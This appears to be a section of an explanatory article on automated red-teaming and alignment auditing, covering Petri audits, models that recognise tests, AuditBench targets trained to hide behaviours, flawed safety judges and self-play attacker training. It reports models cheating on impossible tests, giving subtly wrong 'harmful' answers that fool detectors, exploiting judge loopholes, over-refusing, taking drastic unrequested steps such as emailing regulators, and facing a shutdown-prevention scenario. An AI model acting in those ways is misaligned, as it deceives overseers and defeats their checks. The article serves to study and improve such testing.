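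Fine-tuning cut the number of unsolvable scenes from 606 to 20, which raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The scenes stayed dangerous, with the shortest time to collision averaging 0.58 seconds before and after, and the paths remained about as varied. Before fine-tuning, the generator sometimes had a car in the next lane drive straight into the target's side. Afterwards it produced aggressive cut-ins and risky left turns, which the target could survive by reacting well.

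Mei and colleagues also used a separate model to predict the policy's chance of success in each stored scene, and trained the policy more often on scenes where that chance was lower. Without the solvability step, this rule would favour unsolvable scenes the most. The whole system needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the baseline methods, and the trained policy had fewer collisions in both normal and adversarial traffic. Since 96% of scenes were already solvable, the way scenes were selected may account for much of the reduction in training steps.

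All of this took place in a simulator, and the expert is an imperfect test of whether a crash can be avoided. It has information about where other cars will go, so it can escape situations that would defeat any driver relying on what is visible. It also follows fixed rules, so it may crash in scenes that a more skilful driver would survive.

### How Petri builds a situation out of text

Language-model auditors generate test scenarios for AI assistants, much as these generators do for cars. The best documented is Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. An audit starts with a *seed instruction*, a short description in plain English of what the researcher wants to investigate. In one case study, Anthropic used Petri to investigate when models would report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Petri placed the target model in a fictional company, gave it a routine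 task such as summarising documents for a meeting, and buried evidence of misconduct in the files.

The auditor, itself a language model, plans the audit, writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a deployed model receives before any user message), and invents the tools the target can use. It then writes the user's messages and makes up the results when the target opens a file or sends an email. If an approach leads nowhere, the auditor can *roll back* the conversation to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript on qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and people read the most worrying transcripts.

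For the tool's first release, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions against 14 models. In the case study, models reported wrongdoing more often when their system prompt gave them more freedom to act and when the company's leaders were complicit. Some models tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggested that they may have been following the pattern of a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. If so, the audit partly measured how closely its scenario resembled such a story.

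Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Meridian's later versions include *Petri Bloom*, which generates its own seed instructions from a description of a behaviour, and *Petri Dish*, which runs the target inside the real software of a coding agent, with its real system prompt and tools.

Petri has no equivalent of the expert driver or the statistics of natural traffic. Whether a scene is possible, and whether a well-behaved model could do well in it, depends on the seed and on what the auditor makes up as it goes. Even keeping the facts consistent is hard. *Memphis* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to arrange a lamp delivery while a language model played the rest of the world, using a file of fixed facts. According to the file, a technician could repair a certain number of parts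 each day and store the finished ones, but the simulated technician refused three times to commit to another batch. The agent then dropped part of its plan. A judge who saw only the result could have blamed the agent for the simulator's mistake.

### Audits that look like tests

A situation can be consistent and still look staged, and a target that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates two sources of suspicion. Some clues come from the surroundings, such as an implausible user or contradictory tool results, and a better auditor can avoid them. Others come from the task itself, such as unusual authority or access to secrets, and removing them can remove the temptation the audit was meant to study.

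Petri 2.0 added a model that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends unrealistic ones back for rewriting. Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions by hand. Together, the two changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested. However, opportunities to misbehave now came later and amid more routine material, and some targets missed them. A lower rate of bad behaviour in the new audits can therefore result from targets missing these opportunities.

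Models can also suspect a test without mentioning it. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used a measure that doesn't depend on the target voicing suspicion. A judge model reads two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and picks the more realistic one. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. If the judge could not tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%.

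One experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on debugging tasks with a test that no code could pass and an instruction not to change the tests. These tasks satisfy the second limit because the target can tell the user that the test is impossible to pass. The audits that Petri improvised won only 4.6% of comparisons. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy from raised this to 32.8%. The judge flagged scenes as "too clean" much less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of.

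Adding real materials left the win rate near zero in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown after learning that a new version was about to replace it. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials then raised it to 19.3%. In this case, the task itself revealed that the scenario was a test. The judge is also biased. When Kissane and colleagues had it compare real transcripts with each other, it tended to pick those with harmful requests as the fakes.

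The more realistic debugging audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. This result is mildly reassuring about the older audits, but it covers only one model and one kind of task, and the judge could still identify the improved audits about two-thirds of the time.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes critique refinement, a method that uses the target's ability to spot tests to make audits more realistic. At each turn, the auditor drafts four possible actions. A copy of the target criticises each one, the auditor revises it, and the cycle repeats once. The copy then picks the action that looks most like real use. The table shows the realism win rates for critique refinement and for Dish, which the researchers tested only on coding tasks.

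| Target | Standard audit | Critique refinement | Standard coding audit | Coding audit with Dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Each model judged its own audits, so a low figure can reflect a skilled judge as well as a poor audit. Three of the four models still picked out the Dish audits 97% of the time. They were asked to compare two transcripts, which is probably easier than noticing a test unprompted during a task.

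Unlike Kissane and colleagues, Ahlqvist and colleagues found that realism changed what the audits uncovered. In the standard audits, the harmful part of a request was often obvious, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the realistic ones, it came up gradually within routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 complied more often, in many cases after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5's score for worrying behaviour, by contrast, fell in the realistic audits. Much of its bad behaviour in the standard audits consisted of drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, after it found clear wrongdoing and had no one reasonable to turn to. That situation never arose in the realistic audits.

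The extra realism also made audits stray from their subject, because the criticism led to ordinary scenes rather than the one in the seed instruction. This happened most with GPT-5.5, whose criticism took the audit's goal into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried using the extra computation for longer audits, with 235 auditor turns instead of 30 and free use of rollback. The most worrying branch of each long audit was more worrying than the refined audit but much less realistic. Choosing the branches where the target behaves worst also tends to choose less believable scenes, which resembles a milder form of the maze problem. But the selected branches were also three to five times as long as standard audits, which may have made them easier to spot.

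### Auditors against targets that do not confess

Besides achieving realism, an auditor has to work out what is wrong with the target, and on ordinary models nobody knows the right answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built targets for which the answer is known by giving each version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third cheats on impossible coding tests.

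The researchers trained each behaviour into a model in two ways. They trained one version on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had displayed it. Many of these models revealed the behaviour when asked about it, which would have made the auditor's work too easy, so the researchers trained them not to.

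This second stage also searches for failures and then repairs them. An automated attacker looked for prompts that drew confessions, a classifier picked out the successes, and another model rewrote the replies to remove anything revealing. Some targets then learned only from the rewritten replies, while others also learned from the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, which worked better. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions produced 56 targets. All of them still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model, so the repair had suppressed the confessions without eliminating the behaviour.

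The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned a target until it had written about 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), then made ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour. An audit was a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. It did best, at 58.0%, with a tool that had a helper model write many openings of raw text, outside the chat format, for the target to continue.

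Most of that gain came from targets trained on documents, which is unsurprising because continuing a document resembles how they learned the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time against the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time against the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Against the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse.

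Giving the auditor transcripts from Petri lowered its overall success to 30.9%. The transcripts helped with some behaviours, such as the tendency to agree with mistaken users, which the auditor found in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17. But when the target withheld information out of a strong concern for animal welfare, the auditor found this concern in only 37 of 64 audits, down from 60. Petri's default seeds mostly concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage. Auditors that had read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

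Sheshadri and colleagues use the term *tool-to-agent gap* for cases where a tool turns up good evidence but doesn't help the auditor reach the right conclusion. For one target, the Petri summaries directly described replies that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. This was the hidden behaviour, but auditors mistook it for sycophancy.

The success rates depend heavily on the set-up. A more capable auditor would probably do better. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, report that training improved Haiku 4.5 enough to match the much larger Opus 4.6 on their own auditing tests. But the benchmark may be too easy, because each target acquired one behaviour through a short, narrow round of fine-tuning, which tends to leave recognisable traces in the model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that problems that emerge more diffusely during ordinary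 training could be harder to find.

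## The judge that decides what counts as a failure

Outside benchmarks with planted behaviours, such as AuditBench, nobody knows in advance which replies are failures, so the attacker's reward and the repair step depend on the judge's verdicts.

A judge can raise a *false alarm*, where it counts a harmless reply as a failure, or make a *miss*, where it accepts a real failure. False alarms put acceptable replies into the training data as examples of what to avoid, which teaches the target to refuse more. Misses leave failures unrepaired, and if the judge also supplies the target's reward, the target receives full reward for those failures.

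### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose an attacker makes 100,000 attempts, and 100 of them cause real failures. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies will flag 90 real failures and 999 harmless replies. Only about 8% of the 1,089 flagged replies are real failures, even though the judge classifies about 99% of all replies correctly.

A judge's *precision* is the share of the cases it flags that are real failures. It depends on both the judge and how often the target fails. The table shows the same judge applied to 100,000 attempts on targets with different failure rates.

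| Real failures | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 27,000 | 700 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

As training fixes the target's real failures, false alarms make up a larger share of the next batch of training data. A developer who keeps training on whatever the judge flags will end up mostly teaching the target to avoid replies that were fine.

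Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, saw over-refusal rise after they added a judge that raised many false alarms. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards from Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a reply is harmful. In some runs, they sent replies with uncertain Jev scores to a second judge, GPT-4o-mini. In a human-labelled sample of such replies, GPT-4o-mini flagged 58% of the harmless ones as harmful. The two models trained with both judges refused 50% and 39% of prompts in an over-refusal test, compared with 26% and 16% for those trained with Jev alone. The extra refusals brought no clear gain in safety.

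### How well judges agree with people

Researchers usually validate a judge against human labels, and the results often look good. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that GPT-4 agreed with expert labels 88% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 95% of the time. For *TreeTeaming* (2026), a study of attacks on models that read images, three people labelled 200 randomly chosen replies. Two automated judges matched the majority vote on 91% and 94% of the replies.

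A random sample can contain many easy cases, such as plain refusals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on harder ones. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the replies, and human labellers reviewed 6,642 of those it had flagged. The labellers rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful, although they counted partial compliance and even factually wrong instructions as harm.

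The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. One judge, the HarmBench classifier, correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to undisguised requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

Optimised attacks did not make the harm easier to recognise. One attack used a judge's score to guide its search. On the replies it drew from Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge ranked a harmful reply above a harmless one only 48% of the time, compared with 64% for a similar attack that searched without a judge. Human ratings of harmfulness changed little as the attacks were optimised. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for precision.

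The coin-flip result applies only to replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged, because people labelled no others. Other judges are likely to struggle with those replies too. But flagged replies are what a pipeline trains on. A developer who used this sample for repair would have had more than three harmless replies for every harmful one.

Other judges mostly err in the opposite direction, by missing harmful replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three small chat models, prompted to act as judges, caught only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful replies, though between 81% and 94% of the replies they flagged were harmful.

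Gao suggests multiplying a reported attack success rate by the judge's precision. This corrects for false alarms but not for missed failures, and the precision must be measured on similar data. In Gao's data, about 45% of replies were harmful, and the classifier wrongly flagged roughly 16% of the rest. At that rate, it would raise about 16,000 false alarms in the example with 100 real failures, giving a precision of 0.6%. The actual precision would probably be higher, because a target that rarely fails produces many plain refusals, which are easier to judge.

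### What the attacker and the target gain from a flawed judge

An attacker that earns a reward for every flagged reply can learn to provoke replies that only look harmful. In an example from Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026), a user asks for help with hate mail, and a chatbot advises them to find invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. Four standard judges called the answer harmful, but a person did not.

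Targets can also produce harmless replies of this kind without being trained against the judge. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) found that some models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong. These answers fooled every tested jailbreak detector that reads only the output, but probes of the models' internal activity could still detect them.

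*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, by a team at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, identifies 274 attacks from the team's own attacker that the team's judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had counted as successes for what looked like the wrong reason. One author reviewed them and confirmed that none had achieved its assigned goal. The judge had therefore rewarded false successes, though this does not show that the attacker learned to seek them. Jev rejected 223 of the 274. The team also trained a small model on Opus's verdicts, which raised its agreement with Opus from 53% to 92%. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that copies Opus can also copy its mistakes.

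The same system had a simpler loophole in a task where the attacker had to write a given personal detail in a form that a detector would overlook. The easiest way to avoid detection was to leave the detail out, so the system gave no credit unless it found the detail in the attack.

A target model benefits when the judge misses its failures. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models to compare a reply with an equally safe copy that began with an apology. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy by a margin of 97 percentage points. In a more realistic test with replies from two different models, adding apologies to one model's replies changed its win rate by at most 15 points. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that small changes that left a reply just as harmful could raise a judge's miss rate by 24 percentage points.

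Gao's chat-model judges were also easy to mislead. Adding harmless framing around unchanged harmful text reversed between 57% and 100% of their correct verdicts, compared with 3.4% for the HarmBench classifier. But a search that used the classifier's parameters reversed 21 of 30 verdicts.

A target can learn such tricks in training. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with an open classifier called WildGuard, some of the replies that WildGuard confidently passed were harmful according to a separate judge. In one run, these rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of all replies to harmful prompts. Most of the replies behind this rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. The rise did not appear under a second separate judge, and nobody checked these replies by hand.

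### Why training magnifies a small flaw

The formula for the best attacker under a KL penalty, π₀(*a*) exp(*R*(*a*)/β), shows how far reinforcement learning can multiply a judge's mistakes. Suppose each ordinary attack has a 20% chance of success, and one in every thousand attacks from the untrained attacker contains an odd phrase that never works but that the judge always counts as a success. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of using that phrase by exp((1 − 0.2)/0.1), or about 2,981. About 75% of attacks then contain the phrase, so the same judge's error rate rises from 0.1% to about 75%.

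A model can learn to exploit a flaw in the judge only if it produces answers that exploit the flaw often enough to be rewarded. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems with other language models as judges. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a single punctuation mark. The model almost never gave such answers on its own, so the researchers first taught it to give them occasionally. They defined the *exposure* of a flaw as how often the model produces the worthless answer, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it.

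In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model came to exploit the judge. The first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

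Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. As in Tava's runs, the update compared each answer with others to the same problem, so a reward counted more when few answers earned one. A worthless answer that was accepted had about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones. The same arithmetic applies to an attacker facing a well-defended target. In Tava's set-up, if all 16 attacks on a request failed but the judge wrongly counted one as a success, that attack would get a weight of almost +4, and the attacker would learn nothing else from that request.

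Random mistakes do much less damage. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on programming tasks and, with probability *p*, reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. This reverses the update, so the average update is (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* times the correct one, or 60% of it at *p* = 20%. The trained model scored within 1 percentage point of one trained on correct results, although a loss of up to 2.9 points was within the margin of error. But Plesner and colleagues chose the errors at random each time, so the model had no consistent flaw to learn.

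Lee and colleagues tested what happens when the flaw is consistent. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 replies that people had labelled harmful. The researchers used a separate judge to track such misses during training. In the main Llama run, misses fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of replies to harmful prompts. Misses fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, but the harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so misses made up a growing share of the remaining harm.

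The form of the reward also mattered. When Jev gave only a yes or no, misses rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs, but attack success on a standard benchmark fell from 29% to about 16%. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would have seen an improvement. Misses may have risen because a yes-or-no reward is the same for a reply that Jev rates 49% likely to be harmful as for one it rates 1% likely. The size of the increases is uncertain because, in a human check of two other runs, the separate judge had overstated the level of missed harm seven- to ninefold.

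### Training an auditor that does not invent problems

Rosu and Wang ran into reward exploitation while training Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor. They first used a Petri-derived score for how concerning an investigation of an ordinary production model looked. Their second reward was a yes-or-no reward for investigations of targets whose system prompts gave them a hidden behaviour.

Under these rewards, auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Rosu and Wang grouped 81,000 transcripts by strategy and found that auditors trained on the concern score pressured targets into confessions or failed outright, while those trained on the yes-or-no reward became aggressive and manipulative. An auditor writes much of the transcript the judge reads, so it can make a target look bad without finding anything wrong.

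Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This gives neither investigation an advantage when a target is easy to make look bad, and the reward proved harder to exploit. But every target in these comparisons had a hidden behaviour, so an auditor lost nothing by assuming there was one. The researchers therefore mixed in targets with no hidden behaviour, which they found necessary to keep false alarms low. In the best set-up, these targets made up half of each training batch.

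After three passes through the training data, this auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for Opus 4.6. It scored 99.6 for false-positive calibration. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus 4.6's 13.1, although realism had no separate reward. The auditor learned to run controlled experiments, varying the framing and comparing the target's answers instead of pressing for a confession. It also improved on AuditBench's fine-tuned targets, which it investigated with different software.

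Rosu and Wang's announcement gives no formulas for these scores. The audit quality result therefore shows which of the two auditors did better, but not how much better it is in practice. Similarly, a calibration score of 99.6 may not mean that the auditor wrongly accused 0.4% of harmless targets.

When a judge compares two replies, their order can affect its verdict. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that swapping the order could change a model's win rate by up to 29 percentage points. Developers can reduce this problem by having the judge compare each pair in both orders.

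### Outcomes that a rule can check

Some failures leave a trace that a fixed rule can check, such as the outgoing email in the Gemini tests. An apology does not change the rule's result, but the result can still be wrong if the rule relies on text that the attacker controls.

In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) examined 15 rules that a security tool used to confirm that an attack had worked. They could forge a confirmation for nine of the rules, all of which relied on content an attacker could write. The other six used evidence the attacker could not control, such as a secret created by the tester or a separate check of what the server had stored. The forgeable rule they tested most closely was easier to fool than language-model judges, failing once the attacker controlled 2% of a response, compared with a median of 50% for the judges.

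Requiring evidence that the attacker could not write, or several signals that agreed, cut forged confirmations from 97% to 0%. But the tool then confirmed only 18% of 39 earlier findings, down from 100%. Sending unclear cases to a person kept the tool from missing any of these findings, but it also sent 97% of the attacked cases to reviewers, so an attacker could still waste their time. The protection also assumes that the system under test is not the adversary. If it is, it may see the tester's secrets and forge the evidence.

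A rule also checks only the outcome that someone specified, so a model can pass by exploiting the task instead of completing it. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found such cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Many other failures, such as flattery or dangerous advice, leave no simple trace for a rule to check.

A developer can narrow the question that a language-model judge has to answer. *SafeSearch* (2025), which tests AI search agents with unreliable websites, uses a checklist of specific consequences for each test. With the checklist, GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts matched people's more often, and judges from different model families gave similar attack success rates. The judge can still miss a harmful consequence that isn't on the checklist.

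### More judges and human samples

A second judge helps most when it errs on different cases from the first. The open classifier Llama-Guard-3 also missed 15 of the 30 harmful replies that Jev confidently passed, whereas about 3 would be expected if their errors were independent. Larger models did not solve this problem, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the 10 replies that Jev had confidently passed during training but people labelled as harmful.

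Panels of judges have similar limits. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that carefully chosen panels agreed more closely with people and were harder to sway, but superficial wording still affected their judgments. How a panel's verdict is combined with other checks also matters. When Fujiyama and Shamim's tool accepted a confirmation from either a rule or a panel of language models, attackers fooled it in 99% of cases, compared with 97% for the rule alone and 6% for the panel alone.

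Developers usually check a judge against human labels, but a small set of labels can mislead them if they also tune the judge on it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge reached 80% agreement with people on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but 51.9% on the full set of 54. People also disagree with one another. Lee and colleagues' two annotators had a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two never both labeled one of Jev's confident misses as harmful, so these cases may be borderline.

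Finding misses takes far more human labour than finding false alarms. In the example with 100,000 attempts, reading 100 of the 1,089 flagged cases would show that most are false alarms. The 10 missed failures are spread among 98,911 unflagged replies, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. Reviewers can improve their odds by reading replies on which two judges disagree, but this will not find failures that both judges miss.

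## Training attacker and target together as a game

In joint training, the judge's verdict on each reply sets the reward for both the attacker and the target. If the judge calls a reply harmful, the attacker gains and the target loses, and the next update changes both models. Researchers describe this as a game because each model's best strategy depends on what the other does.

Earlier systems trained the attacker and target in a few large rounds. *MART* (2023) reduced unsafe replies by 53.7% in human evaluation. *DART* (Jiang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) added a check on the diversity of the attacks and reduced unsafe replies from 34.3% to 16%. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) also tested every version of its attacker against every version of its target. After three rounds, the newest target failed on 3% of attacks from the original attacker but on 74% of those from the newest attacker.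 Later systems update both models every few steps.

### Zero-sum games and equilibrium

In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is the other's loss. A *best response* is a strategy that earns a player the highest possible score against the other's current strategy. At a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing only their own strategy.

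Suppose an attacker can ask for something harmful either plainly or as a scene in a novel. The target refuses the plain request but complies with the fictional one. If the attacker always asks plainly, the target is playing a best response, because the attacker never exploits its weakness. But this is not an equilibrium, since the attacker would gain by switching to the fictional request. Once the target refuses both, neither side can gain by changing.

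A target at equilibrium therefore has to withstand the prompts its attacker could send, as well as those it does send.

### One round of Self-RedTeam

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both roles. A round has five steps:

1. The model receives a *seed*, which is a plain request from a public dataset, and an instruction to turn it into an attack. One harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files.
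2. The model reasons in private, then writes a version that keeps the aim of the seed but disguises it.
3. The same model, now playing the target, sees only the rewritten prompt. It also reasons in private before it replies.
4. A judge, usually the open classifier WildGuard, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
5. These three labels determine the target's score, and the attacker gets the same score with the sign reversed. A reinforcement-learning update then changes the shared parameters using the results from both roles.

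To discourage blanket refusal, half of the seeds are harmless, such as a request for a program that reads public government files. The attacker rewrites a harmless seed to look suspicious and scores higher if the target refuses the result.

The target's score has two parts. The harm part rewards harmless replies and penalises harmful ones. The refusal part rewards the target for refusing harmful prompts and for not refusing harmless ones, and penalises the opposite. The table shows the main cases if each part is worth one point.

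| Rewritten prompt | Target's reply | Harm part | Refusal part | Target's score | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a target that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that refuses only the harmful prompts averages 2.

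Liu and colleagues also added rewards that don't depend on who wins. The attacker and target each earn one for following the required format, and the attacker earns another if its prompt stays as harmful or harmless as the seed prompt it started from.

Training with self-play alone made the model worse at ordinary conversation. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 33% to 21%. Mixing in 30,000 examples of ordinary answers written by the original model raised the win rate to 35% but lost some of the safety gain. Attacks from WildJailbreak, a public set based on tactics that people used on real chatbots, succeeded 86% of the time before training, 32% after self-play alone and 49% after self-play with the added examples.

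### A guarantee at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler version of the game. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe reply scores between 0 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0. Write π_A for the attacker's strategy, π_T for the target's, and *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score of reply *y* to prompt *x*. The game is then

$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_T}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_T(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right]$$

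The theorem states that if the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, the target's reply to every possible prompt scores at least zero.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt draws an unsafe reply, which scores −1. An attacker that sent only this prompt would hold the target to −1, so the equilibrium attacker, being a best response, must do the same. A target that refused everything would score at least 0 against any attacker. The target could therefore gain by switching to refusal, which contradicts equilibrium.

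The proof treats the reply to each prompt as fixed, but a language model draws its replies at random, so the proof limits only the average score for each prompt. A target that answered a prompt helpfully half the time, scoring 1, and dangerously the other half, scoring −1, would average 0, which satisfies the bound.

A target that refuses everything also satisfies the bound, and it can be part of an equilibrium. Suppose there is a request for which no reply scores above 0, and the attacker sends only that request. The target cannot gain by becoming more helpful, because no helpful reply to this request scores higher than a refusal, and the attacker cannot gain by changing its prompt, because the target refuses every prompt.

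Only the harmless seeds train the target to be useful, and they don't always work. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B without the private reasoning step, only 2.4% of WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded, but the model answered 53% of harmless requests written to resemble attacks, down from 98% before training. With private reasoning, 14% of attacks succeeded and the model answered 85% of the harmless requests.

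### Testing the premises

The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues state in an appendix. Two models that keep adapting to each other can cycle without converging. The appendix cites as an encouraging sign that the target's rate of harmless replies settled near 100% during training. But WildJailbreak's attacks still succeeded between 21% and 54% of the time against the five finished models. An attacker playing a best response would have used such attacks if it could write them. The near-perfect rate in training is therefore as much evidence of a weak attacker as of a strong target.

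The proof assumes the attacker can send any prompt, and so can switch to whichever one the target handles badly. In practice, the attacker rewrites seeds from one dataset, sends a single message and is penalized for moving away from its original behavior. If it cannot produce a certain kind of attack, training doesn't penalize the target for failing on it. X-Teaming, an attack method that spreads a harmful request over several turns, achieved 44 of 50 goals against the original Qwen2.5-7B and 40 after Self-RedTeam training.

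The rewards for format and for keeping the seed's intent cause a further problem, because they are not part of the zero-sum score. In the appendix, Liu and colleagues treat these requirements as limits on which attackers and targets may play, and the actual rewards as an approximation to those limits. They state that the theorem then applies unchanged, but that its guarantee covers only the permitted attackers.

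This doesn't quite follow, because the proof depends on a target that refuses everything, and the permitted targets must not refuse harmless requests. The proof could instead use a target that refuses every harmful prompt and safely answers every harmless one, but that would assume the permitted targets include such a model, which the training is meant to produce.

The theorem's guarantee assumes that the judge is right. It counts a reply as "safe" if the judge gives it a score of at least zero, so it does not cover harmful replies that the judge misses. Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that their gains do not come only from exploiting WildGuard. Training with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, also improved safety, including on tests scored by WildGuard. Three adaptive attack methods also had fewer successes when scored by separate judges.

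**A refusal scores zero and an unsafe reply scores less.** The scoring used in training meets this condition only if the harm part is worth more than the refusal part. If they are worth the same, as in the table above, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt scores zero, so a score of zero does not mean the reply was safe. Refusing can also be unsafe, for example when someone asks what to do after an overdose.

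### AdvGame's separate models and swapped rewards

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* presents a method called AdvGame. Unlike Self-RedTeam, AdvGame trains the attacker and the target as separate models and gives them rewards that are not strictly opposite.

The argument against using one shared model for both roles is that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is unsafe to deploy as the target. Liu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem and recommend extra safeguards and restricted downloads for their trained models, because someone could use the attacker's instructions to make the models act as attackers.

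The attacker can also pick up the target's tendency to refuse. In Self-RedTeam, the Llama 3.1 8B attacker refused 25% of the 4,527 sampled rewriting tasks, while the Qwen attackers refused at most 0.11%. For its Llama experiments, AdvGame used an attacker whose refusals had been removed.

Sharing parameters between attacker and target roughly halves the memory needed. Liu and colleagues also argue that a model that attacks itself can find its own weaknesses instead of adapting to an outside attacker.

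AdvGame also changes the attacker's reward when the target produces gibberish. Gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal of a harmful request, so the target deserves a low score. If the rewards are exact opposites, the attacker then gets a high score and can win by confusing the target, which may be much easier than finding a real safety failure.

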